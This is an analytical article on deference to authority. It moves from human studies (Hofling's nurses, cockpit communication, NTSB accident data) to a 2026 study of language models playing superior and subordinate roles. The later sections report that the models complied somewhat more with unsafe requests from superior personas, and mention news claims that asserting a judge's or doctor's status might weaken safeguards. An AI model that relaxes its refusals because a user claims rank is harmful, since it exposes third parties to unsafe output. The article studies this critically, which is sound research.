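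Zimbardo replied that the guards had received only general guidance, that he had forbidden physical violence, and that the criticisms did not change his main conclusion that situations can strongly influence behaviour. The guards thought of some of the humiliations themselves, and they differed in how harshly they acted. This shows that some guards went further than their instructions, but not what they would have done without any encouragement.

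*Rethinking the Psychology of Tyranny* (Reicher and Haslam, 2006) describes a mock prison study in which the researchers gave less direction than Zimbardo had in his Stanford prison experiment. They assigned 15 men to be guards or prisoners and did not tell the guards to be harsh. The BBC filmed the study for television. The guards were uncomfortable with their power and failed to work together, while the prisoners united and overthrew them. Zimbardo objected that people who know they are on television will not behave naturally. The objection is fair, though his own participants also knew that researchers were watching them.

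Neither study can show how guards usually behave. The men in each prison influenced one another, so each study is closer to a single case than to 15 or 24 independent observations. A different mix of personalities could have changed either outcome. The Stanford experiment is still worth citing as an example of young men mistreating others after the people in charge had encouraged them to be tough, but not as proof that a guard's role is enough to make people cruel.

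## Does deference to rank cause harm in hospitals, cockpits and other workplaces?

Nurses and pilots have more grounds to question a harmful instruction than Milgram's participants had, but also more reason to obey it. They know their work, and written procedures often support them in questioning a senior colleague. Milgram's participants had never given electric shocks and had no rules to consult, so they had little to go on except the experimenter's word. Across the 21 conditions that Haslam and colleagues combined, 43.6 per cent of them went to 450 volts. Nurses and pilots might obey less often because of their knowledge and procedures, but having to work with their seniors again the next day gives them a reason to obey that Milgram's participants didn't have.

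### The doctor on the telephone

In 1966 Charles Hofling and his colleagues published an experiment on nurses who did not know they were taking part. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes how a man calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on night duty at a psychiatric hospital. None of them had met him. He asked each nurse to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten, whose label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the authorisation form when he arrived in about ten minutes.

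Hospital rules forbade nurses from giving medication on a telephone order, and the drug was not on the ward's stock list. The drug was a harmless placebo, and a hidden observer stopped each nurse before any patient received it. Of the 22 nurses, 21 (95 per cent) began to comply with the order. Because the sample was so small, the true rate in these conditions could plausibly be from about 78 to 99 per cent.

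However, about half of the 21 said afterwards that they had not noticed the dose was too high. The others had noticed but assumed a doctor's dose must be safe. If these accounts are accurate, only about ten of the 22 nurses knowingly set out to exceed the limit. The true number may be higher, because a nurse who has just been caught giving a double dose has reason to say she missed the label. Some nurses may also have read the label carelessly because they trusted the doctor.

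The researchers described the same situation to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, and 31 said they would refuse. Most of them were students, and none was talking to an impatient doctor, so they aren't exactly comparable to the nurses who were telephoned. But they underestimated obedience, as the Yale students did when they expected almost nobody to obey Milgram's experimenter.

The telephoned nurses said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed if a nurse refused. Because nurses broke the rule against telephone orders all the time, it probably no longer worked as a warning. The doctors' annoyance fits Emerson's account of power, because nurses depend on doctors' goodwill to get through each shift.

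### Why other nurses refused

In 1977 Rank and Jacobson repeated the experiment in conditions closer to everyday hospital practice, and nearly all the nurses refused.

| | Hofling and colleagues, 1966 | Rank and Jacobson, 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | A doctor the nurses had never heard of | A real doctor whose name they knew |
| Drug | Astroten, which they had never used | Valium, which they knew well |
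| Colleagues | No one available to ask | Free to consult others |
| Nurses who went along with the overdose | 21 of 22 | 2 of 18 |

Chance cannot explain a gap this large, even with such small samples. But the researchers changed three conditions at once, so they could not tell which one mattered. Nursing may also have changed in the eleven years between the two studies.

The caller's name is the least likely explanation, because a nurse who knows the doctor will probably have to deal with him again, which should make refusing harder. But she can also call him back to check.

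Rank and Jacobson's nurses knew what too much Valium does to a patient, and this probably mattered more than the fact that an overdose of a familiar drug is easier to notice. Hofling's nurses could only guess why the Astroten label set the limit at 10 milligrams. About ten of them noticed the dose, but only one nurse in the whole experiment refused. If all of Rank and Jacobson's nurses had noticed the dose and then behaved like the Hofling nurses who noticed, about nine in ten would have complied, so noticing can't be the whole explanation.

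Colleagues may have helped too, since seeing others refuse greatly reduced obedience in Milgram's experiment. But colleagues do not always prevent obedience. Simply Psychology also describes a 2020 simulation by Delaloye and colleagues in which 48 teams tried to resuscitate a child and an actor playing a senior physician ordered the wrong heart drug. Half the teams followed the order, although each had several professionals who could have objected. Teams were more likely to follow it when their members challenged one another poorly and when the actor behaved more hierarchically. These are only correlations, and an emergency leaves less time for discussion than a telephone call.

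For *When Nurses Obey or Defy Inappropriate Physician Orders*, Krackow and Blass (1995) sent a questionnaire to 500 registered nurses. They asked each nurse to recall a real order that had seemed potentially harmful and that the nurse had either carried out or defied. This method avoids both deception and simulation, but it would miss errors that nurses never noticed, as happened with about half of those who complied in Hofling's experiment.

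### Rank or expertise?

A doctor outranks a nurse and usually knows more about drugs, so it is hard to tell whether a nurse is deferring to rank or to expertise. The nurses who noticed the dose and assumed it was safe were at least partly relying on the doctor's expertise. Some of that trust was reasonable, and only trust beyond that reasonable amount would count as authority bias.

But even well-founded trust in doctors is a poor reason not to check. Suppose that 95 per cent of such orders are correct, that a mistaken one does 100 units of harm, and that the delay while a nurse checks does 1 unit. Giving the drug unchecked then does 0.05 × 100 = 5 units of harm on average, five times as much as checking. In a real emergency the delay could do much more harm, which is why Dr Smith's claim to be in a hurry was such an effective part of the script.

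*The Social Power of a Uniform* (Bickman, 1974) tested authority in a setting where expertise hardly mattered. An experimenter dressed as a civilian, a milkman or a guard stopped people in the street and asked them to pick up a paper bag, give a dime to a stranger or move away from a bus stop. People complied more with the guard than with the other two. Coglode, a website about behavioural research, says that the study involved 153 pedestrians in New York and that 33 per cent complied with the request for money when the civilian asked, compared with 89 per cent when the guard did, though it calls the guard a police officer.

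Expertise doesn't easily explain this difference, because a guard knows no more than anyone else about whether a stranger needs a dime. A uniform alone wasn't enough to make people comply, since the milkman wore one too. People also didn't seem to fear getting into trouble. In a second experiment, according to Simply Psychology, they complied with the guard whether or not he was watching. Bickman concluded that they probably thought a guard had a legitimate right to ask.

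People may instead have complied because the guard's uniform reassured them that the request was not a trick, or because the experimenter spoke more firmly when he wore it. The study is good evidence that signs of authority affect people outside the laboratory, but the requests were nearly harmless, so it doesn't show that people would hurt someone because a guard told them to.

Researchers can also vary expertise while keeping rank roughly equal. In *Herding-like behaviour in medical decision making*, Stoffel, Spencer and colleagues (2024) gave 475 general practitioners in England two written cases with incorrect prescribing advice from either a fellow general practitioner or specialists. Specialists know more about their field but do not normally supervise general practitioners, so a difference in the two sources' influence would reflect expertise more than rank.

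### Hinting at danger

A junior person who sees a problem may mention it so gently that the senior person doesn't act. In aviation, hinting at a danger instead of stating it or saying what to do is often called mitigated speech. Fischer's *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse* gives the example of an Air Florida flight that crashed into the Potomac River in January 1982. There was ice on the aircraft, and a frozen instrument gave the crew a false reading of engine power.

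While the pilots waited to take off, the first officer (the second in command) remarked on the icicles on another plane and called de-icing a losing battle. He later suggested checking the tops of the wings again, but the captain replied that they would probably be leaving soon. During the take-off run, the first officer said the engine readings weren't right. The captain disagreed, and the first officer then said maybe the readings were right.

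The first officer began with hints, but he later proposed a specific check and said outright that something was wrong, and the captain still carried on. The first officer also seems to have been unsure of himself, so his wording may have reflected real doubt as well as deference, and clearer speech alone might not have prevented the crash. A single accident also can't show how often hints fail, because flights on which the captain responds to a hint and lands safely aren't investigated.

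Fischer and Orasanu (1999), in *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication*, compared the two ranks directly. They gave 69 captains and 88 first officers from three US airlines eight short descriptions of incidents in which the other pilot was making a mistake, such as flying towards a thunderstorm. The participants wrote down exactly what they would say.

The researchers sorted these answers by how direct they were. "Turn 30° right" is a command. "I think we need to deviate right about now" is a crew obligation statement, in which the speaker presents the necessary action as a shared duty. "That return at 25 miles looks mean" is a hint, because the speaker mentions the storm on the radar but leaves the captain to decide what to do about it.

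Captains used commands about three times as often as first officers, who used hints about three times as often as captains. Both became more direct when the danger was greater. Commands rose from 47 to 63 per cent of captains' requests, and statements of what the crew had to do rose from 4 to 16 per cent of first officers' requests. But hints remained first officers' most common choice, and according to Fischer, only 47 per cent of their answers in dangerous situations were direct requests, up from 24 per cent in safer ones.

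Politeness theory predicts that people will soften a correction when the mistake is embarrassing. Pilots did not generally do this, but in high-risk situations, where a misunderstood hint could do the most damage, first officers corrected a captain's embarrassing mistakes more indirectly than his minor ones.

The difference between ranks also appeared among 376 pilots from three European countries, but it was smaller. In a comparison of about 30 female US pilots with men of similar experience, rank affected how directly pilots spoke, but gender did not.

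It is less clear that hints work badly. In an earlier analysis of cockpit conversations, cited by Fischer, Linde (1988) found that captains were less likely to act on a first officer's suggestion when it was indirect. But when Fischer and Orasanu asked 31 captains to rate possible messages from a first officer, the captains rated hints as more effective than commands.

The captains' ratings are weak evidence about safety because the researchers defined an effective message partly as one that keeps a positive atmosphere in the crew, which counts against commands. They also asked the captains to imagine having just made the mistake described. A captain who knows he is at the wrong altitude will easily understand a hint about it, but the captain who most needs the hint hasn't noticed the mistake. Captains and first officers both gave high ratings to crew obligation statements, which state the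 action clearly without ordering anyone to take it. These seem better than hints when time is short.

All these pilots wrote their answers without time pressure, and they gave only their first response. A first officer who hints once may speak plainly a few seconds later if the captain does nothing.

### Errors that nobody challenged

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents in the United States. Its 1994 report, *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers*, covers 37 accidents from 1978 to 1990 that the crew's actions had caused or contributed to. Investigators identified 302 errors. Seventy of these were failures to monitor or challenge another crew member's mistake, and they occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents. The unchallenged mistake was a cause of the accident in 53 of the 70 failures and contributed to it in another 12.

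First officers were responsible for 54 of the 70 failures, but they also did most of the monitoring, because the captain was flying in more than 80 per cent of the accidents. The count alone therefore doesn't show that rank kept them quiet. A fairer measure is each rank's failures as a share of the mistakes it could have challenged.

Captains made 158 errors other than failures to challenge, while first officers and flight engineers made 74. The junior officers failed to challenge 60 times and captains 10 times. If each group's failures all concerned the other's errors, investigators recorded a failure to challenge for about 38 per cent of captains' errors (60 of 158) and 14 per cent of junior officers' errors (10 of 74).

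We would expect this difference if people find it harder to correct a superior, but the two groups also made different kinds of mistakes. Captains made 49 of the 51 errors in tactical decisions, and these were often failures to act, such as not abandoning an unstable approach. A failure to act is hard to challenge even between equals, because there may be no obvious moment to speak up.

The investigators also could not tell whether a first officer had missed an error or had noticed it and said nothing. More than half of the first officers were in their first year in that position, so some may not have recognised the danger. As with doctors and nurses, the higher-ranking person usually also had more experience.

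Captains and first officers normally take turns flying, yet the captain was flying in 13 of the 15 accidents that the NTSB thought gave the least biased count. Taken at face value, that would make an accident more than six times as likely when the captain flew. The NTSB drew no conclusion from the imbalance. It could mean that first officers correct captains less readily than captains correct them, but a captain who is flying also has less attention to spare. In a NASA simulator experiment, captains took longer to decide to shut down a faulty engine when they were at the controls.

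### Can training help people to speak up?

Airlines have tried to solve this problem with crew resource management, which trains crews to share information and decisions. It also teaches junior pilots to argue for the action they think best, even if this leads to conflict. In 1994 the NTSB recommended that crews also practise in simulators, and suggested that the flying pilot could make a deliberate mistake for the other pilot to challenge. Research by NASA and the US aviation regulator had found that improvements in attitude after an initial course tended to disappear without further training.

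Deference in the cockpit was still a problem in 2009. Flight Safety Foundation describes a crash that year in which the captain continued the approach while the crew struggled with uneven wing flaps, and the first officer did not push him to reconsider. The NTSB then asked for role-playing or simulator exercises to teach first officers to be assertive and captains to welcome it. The crash doesn't show that earlier training had failed, because nobody has counted the flights on which a first officer spoke up and nothing went wrong.

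More recent research mostly measures whether people speak up. In a dissertation based on data from 1,600 experienced pilots at a leading US airline, Perkins concludes that training in interpersonal skills makes pilots less likely to keep concerns to themselves. These skills include recognising bias, communicating well and creating psychological safety, the sense that people can speak without being punished. Perkins expects this to make flying safer. That is plausible, but major accidents are too rare for a study of 1,600 pilots to show whether training prevents them.

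Simulations in medicine have a similar limit, since no real patient can benefit. In a 2022 experiment by Violato and colleagues, 59 students of respiratory therapy and paramedicine watched an actor playing a senior anaesthesiologist repeatedly fail to insert a breathing tube into a mannequin. Thirty-eight challenged him directly and 21 did not. The researchers gave some students a writing task, but it made no significant difference. Students under a heavier mental load challenged him more, which the researchers had not expected.

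An increase in speaking up may reduce harm by much less than it seems, because a warning helps only if someone notices the error and the senior person responds:

P(error corrected) = P(junior notices) × P(junior speaks, given that they notice) × P(senior acts, given that they speak)

Suppose a junior notices half of a senior's serious errors and mentions 40 per cent of those, and the senior acts on half the warnings. The pair then corrects 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10 per cent of the errors. If training gets the junior to mention 80 per cent of the errors they notice, the pair corrects 20 per cent of the total, which still leaves most errors uncorrected. If the senior also learns to act on 90 per cent of warnings, the share corrected rises to 36 per cent.

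So there is a good case for training captains and senior doctors as well as their juniors. To test whether the training reduces harm, a hospital group could randomly assign some wards to receive it and count the medication errors that reach patients. These errors are much more common than air crashes, so a trial of reasonable size might detect a change. The researchers would have to count errors from records rather than staff reports, because staff who have learned to speak up will probably report more errors even if they make fewer.

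## What happens when language models are given unequal roles?

Vijjini and colleagues, who produced the exchange between the principal and the history teacher, looked for all four effects of power in conversations between language models. They are computer scientists at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and presented the study in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

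When one language model plays a teacher and another plays the principal, neither depends on the other in Emerson's sense. The teacher model, for example, has no job to lose. If rank changes what the models write, the change must come from the role descriptions and from what the models learned in training about how people in such roles talk.

### How the researchers set up the conversations

The researchers chose 14 pairs of jobs in which one person outranks the other, including principal and teacher, justice and lawyer, bishop and priest, and head chef and sous-chef. They gave each model a persona (a short description of a character to play) from a large public collection. To check that the pairs were unequal, they asked three people to judge each of 50 pairs of personas. The judges saw a difference in rank in 96.5 per cent of cases.

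But the personas differ in personality as well as rank. One assistant coach "respects her superior's decisions", and one lab assistant is ambitious. A model playing this coach may defer to the head coach because of how her character is described, rather than because of her rank.

The six main models were Meta's Llama 3.1 in two sizes, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Microsoft's Phi-3, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. The same model played both parts in each conversation, so a difference between the two speakers can't come from one model being more capable. The conversations ran for up to 15 turns. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence chatbots adopt human power dynamics and social biases in conversations*, reports 576 conversations for the pronoun test and 1,270 for the coordination test.

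The researchers named the four effects after those in the research on people, but only the pronoun measure is close to the original.

| Effect | What the best-known human studies measured | What the model study measured |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | Share of I-words and we-words used by people of higher and lower rank | Share of I-words and we-words used by personas of higher and lower rank |
| Language coordination | Whether a reply was more likely to contain a style marker when the remark before it did | How many of eight markers a speaker used at a rate closer to the partner's usual rate than to the speaker's own |
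| Authority bias | What people said they believed after reading or hearing an argument | Whether another language model labelled the replies as convinced |
| Harmful compliance | Whether a person kept giving what seemed to be electric shocks | Whether another language model labelled the replies as giving in to an unsafe request |

No people took the same tests, so the study can show whether rank affects the models in the same direction as it affects people, but not whether the effect is about the same size.

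### "I" and "we"

Kacewicz and colleagues found that people of lower rank say "I" more and "we" less. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern. I-words made up 2.32 per cent of its words in low-status roles and 1.66 per cent in high-status ones. The table gives the shares for all six models after ten turns.

| Model | I-words, low status | I-words, high status | We-words, low status | We-words, high status |
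|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.34% | 1.69% | 2.94% | 3.64% |
| GPT-5 | 1.29% | 0.83% | 3.27% | 3.77% |
| Llama 3.1 (larger) | 2.44% | 2.36% | 4.18% | 4.38% |
| Llama 3.1 (smaller) | 2.04% | 1.95% | 3.89% | 4.05% |
| Phi-3 | 0.64% | 0.67% | 1.88% | 1.84% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.24% | 0.24% | 0.93% | 0.93% |

Qwen and Phi showed no real difference in I-word use between low- and high-status speakers. The researchers count the two Llama models as showing the effect, but the gaps for those models are tiny. A rough calculation from the spread of the scores suggests that a randomly chosen low-status speaker played by GPT-4.1 would use a larger share of I-words than a randomly chosen high-status one nearly 70 per cent of the time. For the smaller Llama model, the figure is about 52 per cent, where chance would give 50.

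One of the printed conversations suggests where GPT-4.1's gap comes from. A senior scientist and a lab assistant review a method for analysing genetic data. I-words make up 6.25 per cent of the assistant's words and 2.13 per cent of the scientist's. The assistant mostly says "I" when asking questions, thanking the scientist and offering to do things, such as summarising a paper. The scientist mostly comments on these offers. People in these jobs might well divide the talking the same way, but then their tasks would explain the pronouns just as well as their status does. The same may be true in the human studies.

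The result also depends on how the conversation begins. In another test with the smaller Llama model, the researchers took the first nine turns from a collection of everyday dialogues and had the model continue in its two roles. The gap in I-words grew about fivefold, from 0.06 to 0.31 percentage points, while the gap in we-words grew only from 0.16 to 0.20. The researchers nevertheless write that the change had little impact.

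*Are Human Interactions Replicable by Generative Agents?* (2025) followed the design of Kacewicz and colleagues more closely, replacing the human leaders and followers with language models. Most of the models did not show the human pattern, so the effect seems to depend on the model and the task.

### Did the models echo each other?

The 2012 measure of coordination compares each reply with the remark just before it. Vijjini and colleagues instead compared rates over a longer stretch of conversation. Suppose articles usually make up 7 per cent of a teacher's words and 8 per cent of a principal's. If articles make up more than 7.5 per cent of the teacher's words when she talks to the principal, she is closer to the principal's usual rate than to her own, and she counts as having coordinated on that marker. The score is the number of markers, out of eight, on which she coordinated.

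The smaller Llama model averaged 7.1 in low-status roles and 6.7 in high-status ones, and Qwen averaged 7.1 and 7.0. The two GPT models scored a little above 4. None of the differences between high and low status was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the models adapt to each other about equally, whereas people with less power adapt more.

But a score near 4 can arise when nobody is adapting. A speaker's use of articles varies from one conversation to the next for all sorts of reasons, including the topic. Suppose the teacher's rate typically varies by about one percentage point, and she ignores the principal's style completely. The chance that articles count is the chance that her rate happens to fall on the principal's side of the midpoint:

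| Teacher's usual rate | Principal's usual rate | Chance that a marker counts | Expected score out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0% | 7.1% | 48% | 3.8 |
| 7.0% | 8.0% | 31% | 2.5 |
| 7.0% | 9.0% | 16% | 1.3 |

The expected score gets closer to 4 as the two usual rates become more alike, and they are probably very similar here because the same model plays both roles. Counting heads in eight coin tosses would give an average of 4, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. GPT-5's scores in high-status roles were similar, averaging 4.1 to 4.4 at different points in the conversation, with standard deviations of 1.4 to 1.7, so there is little sign that GPT-5 was echoing anyone.

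The scores near 7 are clearly above chance but hard to interpret. If the teacher and the principal both moved to the same rate, that rate would be closer to one speaker's usual rate than the other's, so the marker would count for only one of them. It can count for both only if they swap, with the principal using less than 7.5 per cent articles and the teacher more. Qwen's two scores add up to 14.1 out of a possible 16. If both come from the same conversations, the speakers must have swapped on at least six of the eight markers on average (14.1 − 8 = 6.1). People who accommodate each other usually become more alike, so it would be strange if the models swapped styles.

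The high scores may come from how the researchers calculated them. They describe the measure differently in the instructions they gave the models in a later test. There, a marker counts if a speaker's average over all conversations is closer to its average with partners of a different rank than to its average with partners of the same rank. An overall average is always closer to the average of whichever group contributed more to it, so a speaker with more conversations across ranks than within them would score 8 by this definition without adapting. If the researchers published the rates for each marker, others could check which calculation they used.

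We can't safely conclude that the models differ from people here, because the link between power and echoing in people is weak and depends on the measure. This measure might not detect it in people either.

### Persuasion

For the persuasion test, the researchers used the first two turns of persuasive dialogues from a collection of 13,000. In the first turn, one speaker makes a case, such as for more spending on special education, and in the second, the other speaker objects. The models then continued the argument in their roles, with the superior as the persuader in some conversations and the subordinate in others. A language model judged whether the other speaker was not convinced, partially convinced or fully convinced, and the researchers counted both partial and full conviction as persuasion.

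The table shows results from the first five turns and from the compliance test described below. All figures are percentages of conversations.

| Model | Persuaded by a subordinate | Persuaded by a superior | Complied with a subordinate | Complied with a superior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 25.0 | 30.9 | 8.1 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3.1 (smaller) | 20.5 | 26.6 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.1 (larger) | 16.9 | 22.5 | 5.8 | 7.9 |
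| Phi-3 | 18.3 | 24.7 | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.2 | 25.6 | 6.3 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5 | 15.8 | 18.7 | 5.4 | 7.6 |

Superiors persuaded more often in all six models, by 2.9 to 6.4 percentage points. If rank made no difference, the chance of all six gaps favouring the superior would be one in 64. The evidence is a little weaker than this suggests, because the models argued about the same topics and so their results weren't fully independent.

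The gap for any one model is much less certain. The researchers describe ten conversations for each pair of roles and found suitable topics for 11 of the 14 pairs. If each of Qwen's two percentages comes from about 110 conversations, the true gap could plausibly be from about −6 to 18 points.

We also can't tell how much of the gap is authority bias. Only the first two turns were fixed. After that, the model playing the superior wrote its own arguments, which may have been better or more forceful than the subordinate's. Hovland and Weiss avoided this problem by attributing the same article to different sources. The superior may also know more about the subject, which would justify some of its greater influence.

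*Belief in Authority* (2026) suggests another reason why superiors might win more arguments. In discussions between models, those given authoritative roles prevailed because they kept to their positions while the others were flexible, not because the others actively conformed. If that happened here too, part of the gap would come from the superior holding firm rather than from the subordinate giving extra weight to rank. Researchers could test this by writing all the persuader's turns in advance and changing only the job title.

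### Unsafe requests

The compliance test used requests that models are supposed to refuse, but some were very mild, such as asking for an inappropriate joke. In one printed conversation, a judge keeps pressing a lawyer to say what is annoying about a neighbour, and the lawyer invents increasingly detailed complaints. This is unkind to the neighbour, but far less serious than giving a 450-volt shock to a man who has stopped answering.

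Every model complied more often when a superior asked. Qwen had the largest gap, complying with 11.5 per cent of requests from superiors and 8.1 per cent of those from subordinates. But these figures include partial compliance, which the judge's instructions define as giving hints or incomplete answers, or mixing refusal with some compliance. Qwen complied fully with only 3.1 per cent of requests from superiors and 2.0 per cent of those from subordinates.

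Milgram's participants almost never gave the strongest shock unless the experimenter told them to raise the level. But Qwen complied with subordinates about 70 per cent as often as with superiors (8.1 / 11.5), so most of its compliance doesn't depend on the requester's higher rank. The study also has no counterpart to the distress Milgram's participants showed.

The design also can't show whether the extra compliance came from the requester's high rank or the responder's low rank, because a model answering a superior was always playing a subordinate, and vice versa. If the requester's rank matters, anyone who claims to be a judge might get more unsafe answers. But if it's the responder's rank, the risk comes from telling a model to play an assistant or a trainee, whoever is asking. Researchers could separate the two effects by having principals make the same requests of other principals,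 and teachers of other teachers.

### Can a language model judge the results?

The model judge in both tests was a version of GPT-5. To check its labels, people reviewed 300 conversations, 50 for each task from each of three models. They agreed with the judge 83 per cent of the time on whether there was any compliance, and 80 per cent of the time on whether there was any persuasion. When they also had to distinguish partial from full compliance or persuasion, agreement fell to 68 and 65 per cent respectively. The reviewers saw the judge's label before saying whether they agreed with it, which probably made agreement higher than if they had labelled the conversations themselves.

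Agreement of around 80 per cent is not very reassuring when the behaviour is rare. For Qwen, reviewers disagreed with the judge about compliance in 21 per cent of cases. The judge found compliance in only about 10 per cent of Qwen's conversations. Even if every one of those labels was wrong, another 11 per cent must have been cases where the reviewers saw compliance and the judge didn't. If the reviewed conversations were typical, then by human standards Qwen's real rate of compliance was somewhere between about 11 and 31 per cent:

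Real rate = 10% + missed cases − false alarms, where missed cases + false alarms = 21%

This estimate is rough, since it comes from only 50 conversations, but it shows that the reported rates could be far too low.

Errors like these would create a false gap between superiors and subordinates only if the judge model made more of them on one side. This could happen because the judge model read the whole conversation, which often showed who outranked whom. A lawyer's "Your Honor" might make a reply look more compliant than it is. The judge model is also a version of a model that the study found to be affected by rank. The researchers could rule out this bias by removing titles and other signs of status before the judge model reads the replies.

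### Longer conversations, larger models and further training

The researchers divided the conversations into three parts, ending at turns 5, 10 and 15, and report that status affects pronouns, persuasion and compliance most strongly at the start. The declines are small. Qwen's persuasion gap fell from 5.9 to 5.5 to 5.1 points, and its compliance gap from 3.4 to 3.2. GPT-5's persuasion gap hardly changed (2.9, 3.0 and 2.8). Its gap in I-words fell from 0.52 to 0.40 points, but its gap in we-words rose slightly between turns 5 and 10. The persuasion rates usually given for Qwen as a whole, 25.0 and 30.9 per cent, match those for the first five turns, when they were highest.

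Coordination rose over the conversation in the smaller models. For example, Qwen's score in high-status roles went from 5.9 to 6.9. If the later scores draw on more text, the score could rise even if the model adapted no more than before. Chance affects word counts more in short texts, which would pull the early scores towards 4.

To study the effect of model size, the researchers compared a small and a large model from each of three families. The table shows the superiors' success rate minus the subordinates', in percentage points.

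| Family | Persuasion gap, small model | Persuasion gap, large model | Compliance gap, small model | Compliance gap, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 6.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Qwen | 4.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Mistral | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 | −0.2 |

Larger models seem less affected by rank, but the Llama figures conflict with others in the same study. In this comparison, superiors persuaded the larger Llama model 18.5 per cent of the time. In the results by turn, they persuaded it 22.5 per cent of the time in the first five turns and never less than 20.9 per cent. Using the 22.5 figure, the larger model's persuasion gap would be 5.6 points, almost the same as the smaller model's 6.1. Its compliance gap would be 2.1 points, slightly more than the smaller model's. That leaves the Qwen and Mistral families as evidence for an effect of size, but the small Qwen model's figures also differ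 between the two sets of results. Its compliance with superiors is 7.3 per cent in one and 11.5 per cent in the other.

The paper also has smaller inconsistencies. Qwen has eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in one place in the text, but seven billion in the tables. The researchers say they limited each turn to 128 tokens, or roughly 95 words, but some turns in the printed conversations have more than 200. All this is a reason to wait for someone to repeat the analysis before relying on differences of one or two points, though it doesn't show that the main results are wrong.

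Developers first train a model to predict text, then usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and often tune it further on people's preferences between answers. The researchers also compared models before and after this preference tuning, and found that it made little difference. In a Mistral model, the persuasion gap was 3.4 points before it and 3.8 after, and the compliance gap was 3.6 before and 3.4 after. The pronoun effect became a little stronger. In another model, OLMo, the pronoun effect was reversed before preference tuning, with superiors saying "I" slightly more than subordinates.

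The researchers infer that the effects on persuasion and compliance come mainly from the first stage of training and from the conversation itself. But both versions of each model had already been trained on examples of good answers, and might have learned to defer to rank from those. To find out, researchers would have to test a model trained only to predict text.

### Telling the models to ignore rank

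In a final experiment, the researchers gave the models a definition of each effect and told them to show a high degree of it, a low degree or none. The table shows the results for two of the models. In each cell, the first percentage is for subordinates who made the argument or request, and the second is for superiors who did.

| Result | No instruction | "High" | "Low" | "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
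| GPT-5, persuaded | 15.8 / 18.7 | 15.5 / 18.0 | 5.4 / 6.9 | 1.6 / 1.8 |
| GPT-5, complied | 5.4 / 7.6 | 5.1 / 7.2 | 1.2 / 1.5 | 0.2 / 0.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, persuaded | 25.0 / 30.9 | 24.1 / 29.7 | 21.0 / 26.3 | 19.4 / 23.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, complied | 8.1 / 11.5 | 7.9 / 11.0 | 6.7 / 9.4 | 6.0 / 8.2 |

One added instruction cut GPT-5's compliance with these unsafe requests to 0.2 and 0.3 per cent, which is useful if it holds up in real use. The drop is not surprising, because the instruction described harmful compliance as carrying out unsafe or unethical requests from someone of higher status, and then told the model not to do it. GPT-5 also refused subordinates more often, so the instruction probably worked as a general reminder to refuse unsafe requests.

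The persuasion result is less encouraging than it looks. If GPT-5 had only stopped taking rank into account, superiors and subordinates should each have persuaded it about 16 per cent of the time, but hardly anyone did. A history teacher who reacted this way to advice about authority bias would reject the principal's good ideas along with the bad ones, and her colleagues' ideas too.

Instructions about style sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect. When GPT-4.1 was told to show no pronoun effect, its superiors' rate of we-words was 1.13 percentage points higher than its subordinates', compared with 0.70 points after ten turns with no instruction. GPT-5 scored higher on coordination when told to avoid it than when told to do a lot of it. This may be because the instructions defined the pronoun effect as a statistically significant difference in usage without specifying which pronouns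 or which speaker, and a model can't run a significance test on a conversation it is still having.

### How the news described the study

Anvesh Rao Vijjini told Dolan that when researchers tell a chatbot "it's the boss, it starts talking like a boss". This fits the pronoun results for the GPT models, but not those for Qwen or Phi. Dolan also writes that agents were "much more likely" to change their minds when a superior argued, and that Qwen's rate of doing so rose when a superior made the same argument. The rise was about six percentage points, and only the opening of the argument was the same.

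According to Dolan, the open-source models "failed to adjust" when told to ignore rank. The researchers say these models stayed within one or two per cent of their usual rates, but their table shows a larger change for Qwen. Superiors persuaded it 30.9 per cent of the time without the instruction and 23.8 per cent with it. The gap between superiors and subordinates also shrank, but only from 5.9 to 4.4 points.

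Other reports went further than the results support. The models talked to other models and showed no significant status gap in coordination, but Electronics For You's *AI may become more obedient when faced with authority, study finds* describes models that talked to users and "consistently mirrored" four human behaviours. The highest compliance rate among the six main models was 11.5 per cent, most of it partial. A Ukrainian report, 24 Канал's *Синдром підлеглого* ("Subordinate syndrome", 2026), still warns that a chatbot in a subordinate role may ignore basic safety protocols.

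Dolan suggests that safeguards could weaken if a user claims to be a judge or a doctor. The study did not test this, because the model that answered was also playing someone of lower rank, which an ordinary chatbot usually isn't. Newer models released since the study may also react differently. A direct test would keep a current model in its normal assistant role and have people make the same requests, with only some claiming to be a judge or a doctor.

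## Do other experiments on language models agree, and should models behave like people?

Other experiments also find that rank can change how readily a language model gives way, but the size of the effect depends on how researchers state the rank. In the 2026 study of all four effects, models gave way to an argument 2.9 to 6.4 percentage points more often when a superior made it. Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, found a 35-point gap between two copies of one model after telling them whose judgement should count for more.

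### Deference between two models

Barkett adapted the standard experiment of status characteristics theory to pairs of models. Two separate runs of a model read the same film review and rated its sentiment from 0 (completely negative) to 1 (completely positive). Each then received a description of its partner, saw both ratings and gave a final one. The prompt told each run that it was legitimate to consider its partner's view and that only accuracy mattered.

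A model counted as deferring if its final rating moved towards its partner's first rating by more than 0.01:

Deference rate = trials in which the model moved towards its partner / all trials

Barkett used two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 nano and the older, weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| First model | Second model | Status | First model deferred | Second model deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-4.1 nano | First is senior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
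| GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-4.1 nano | Equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
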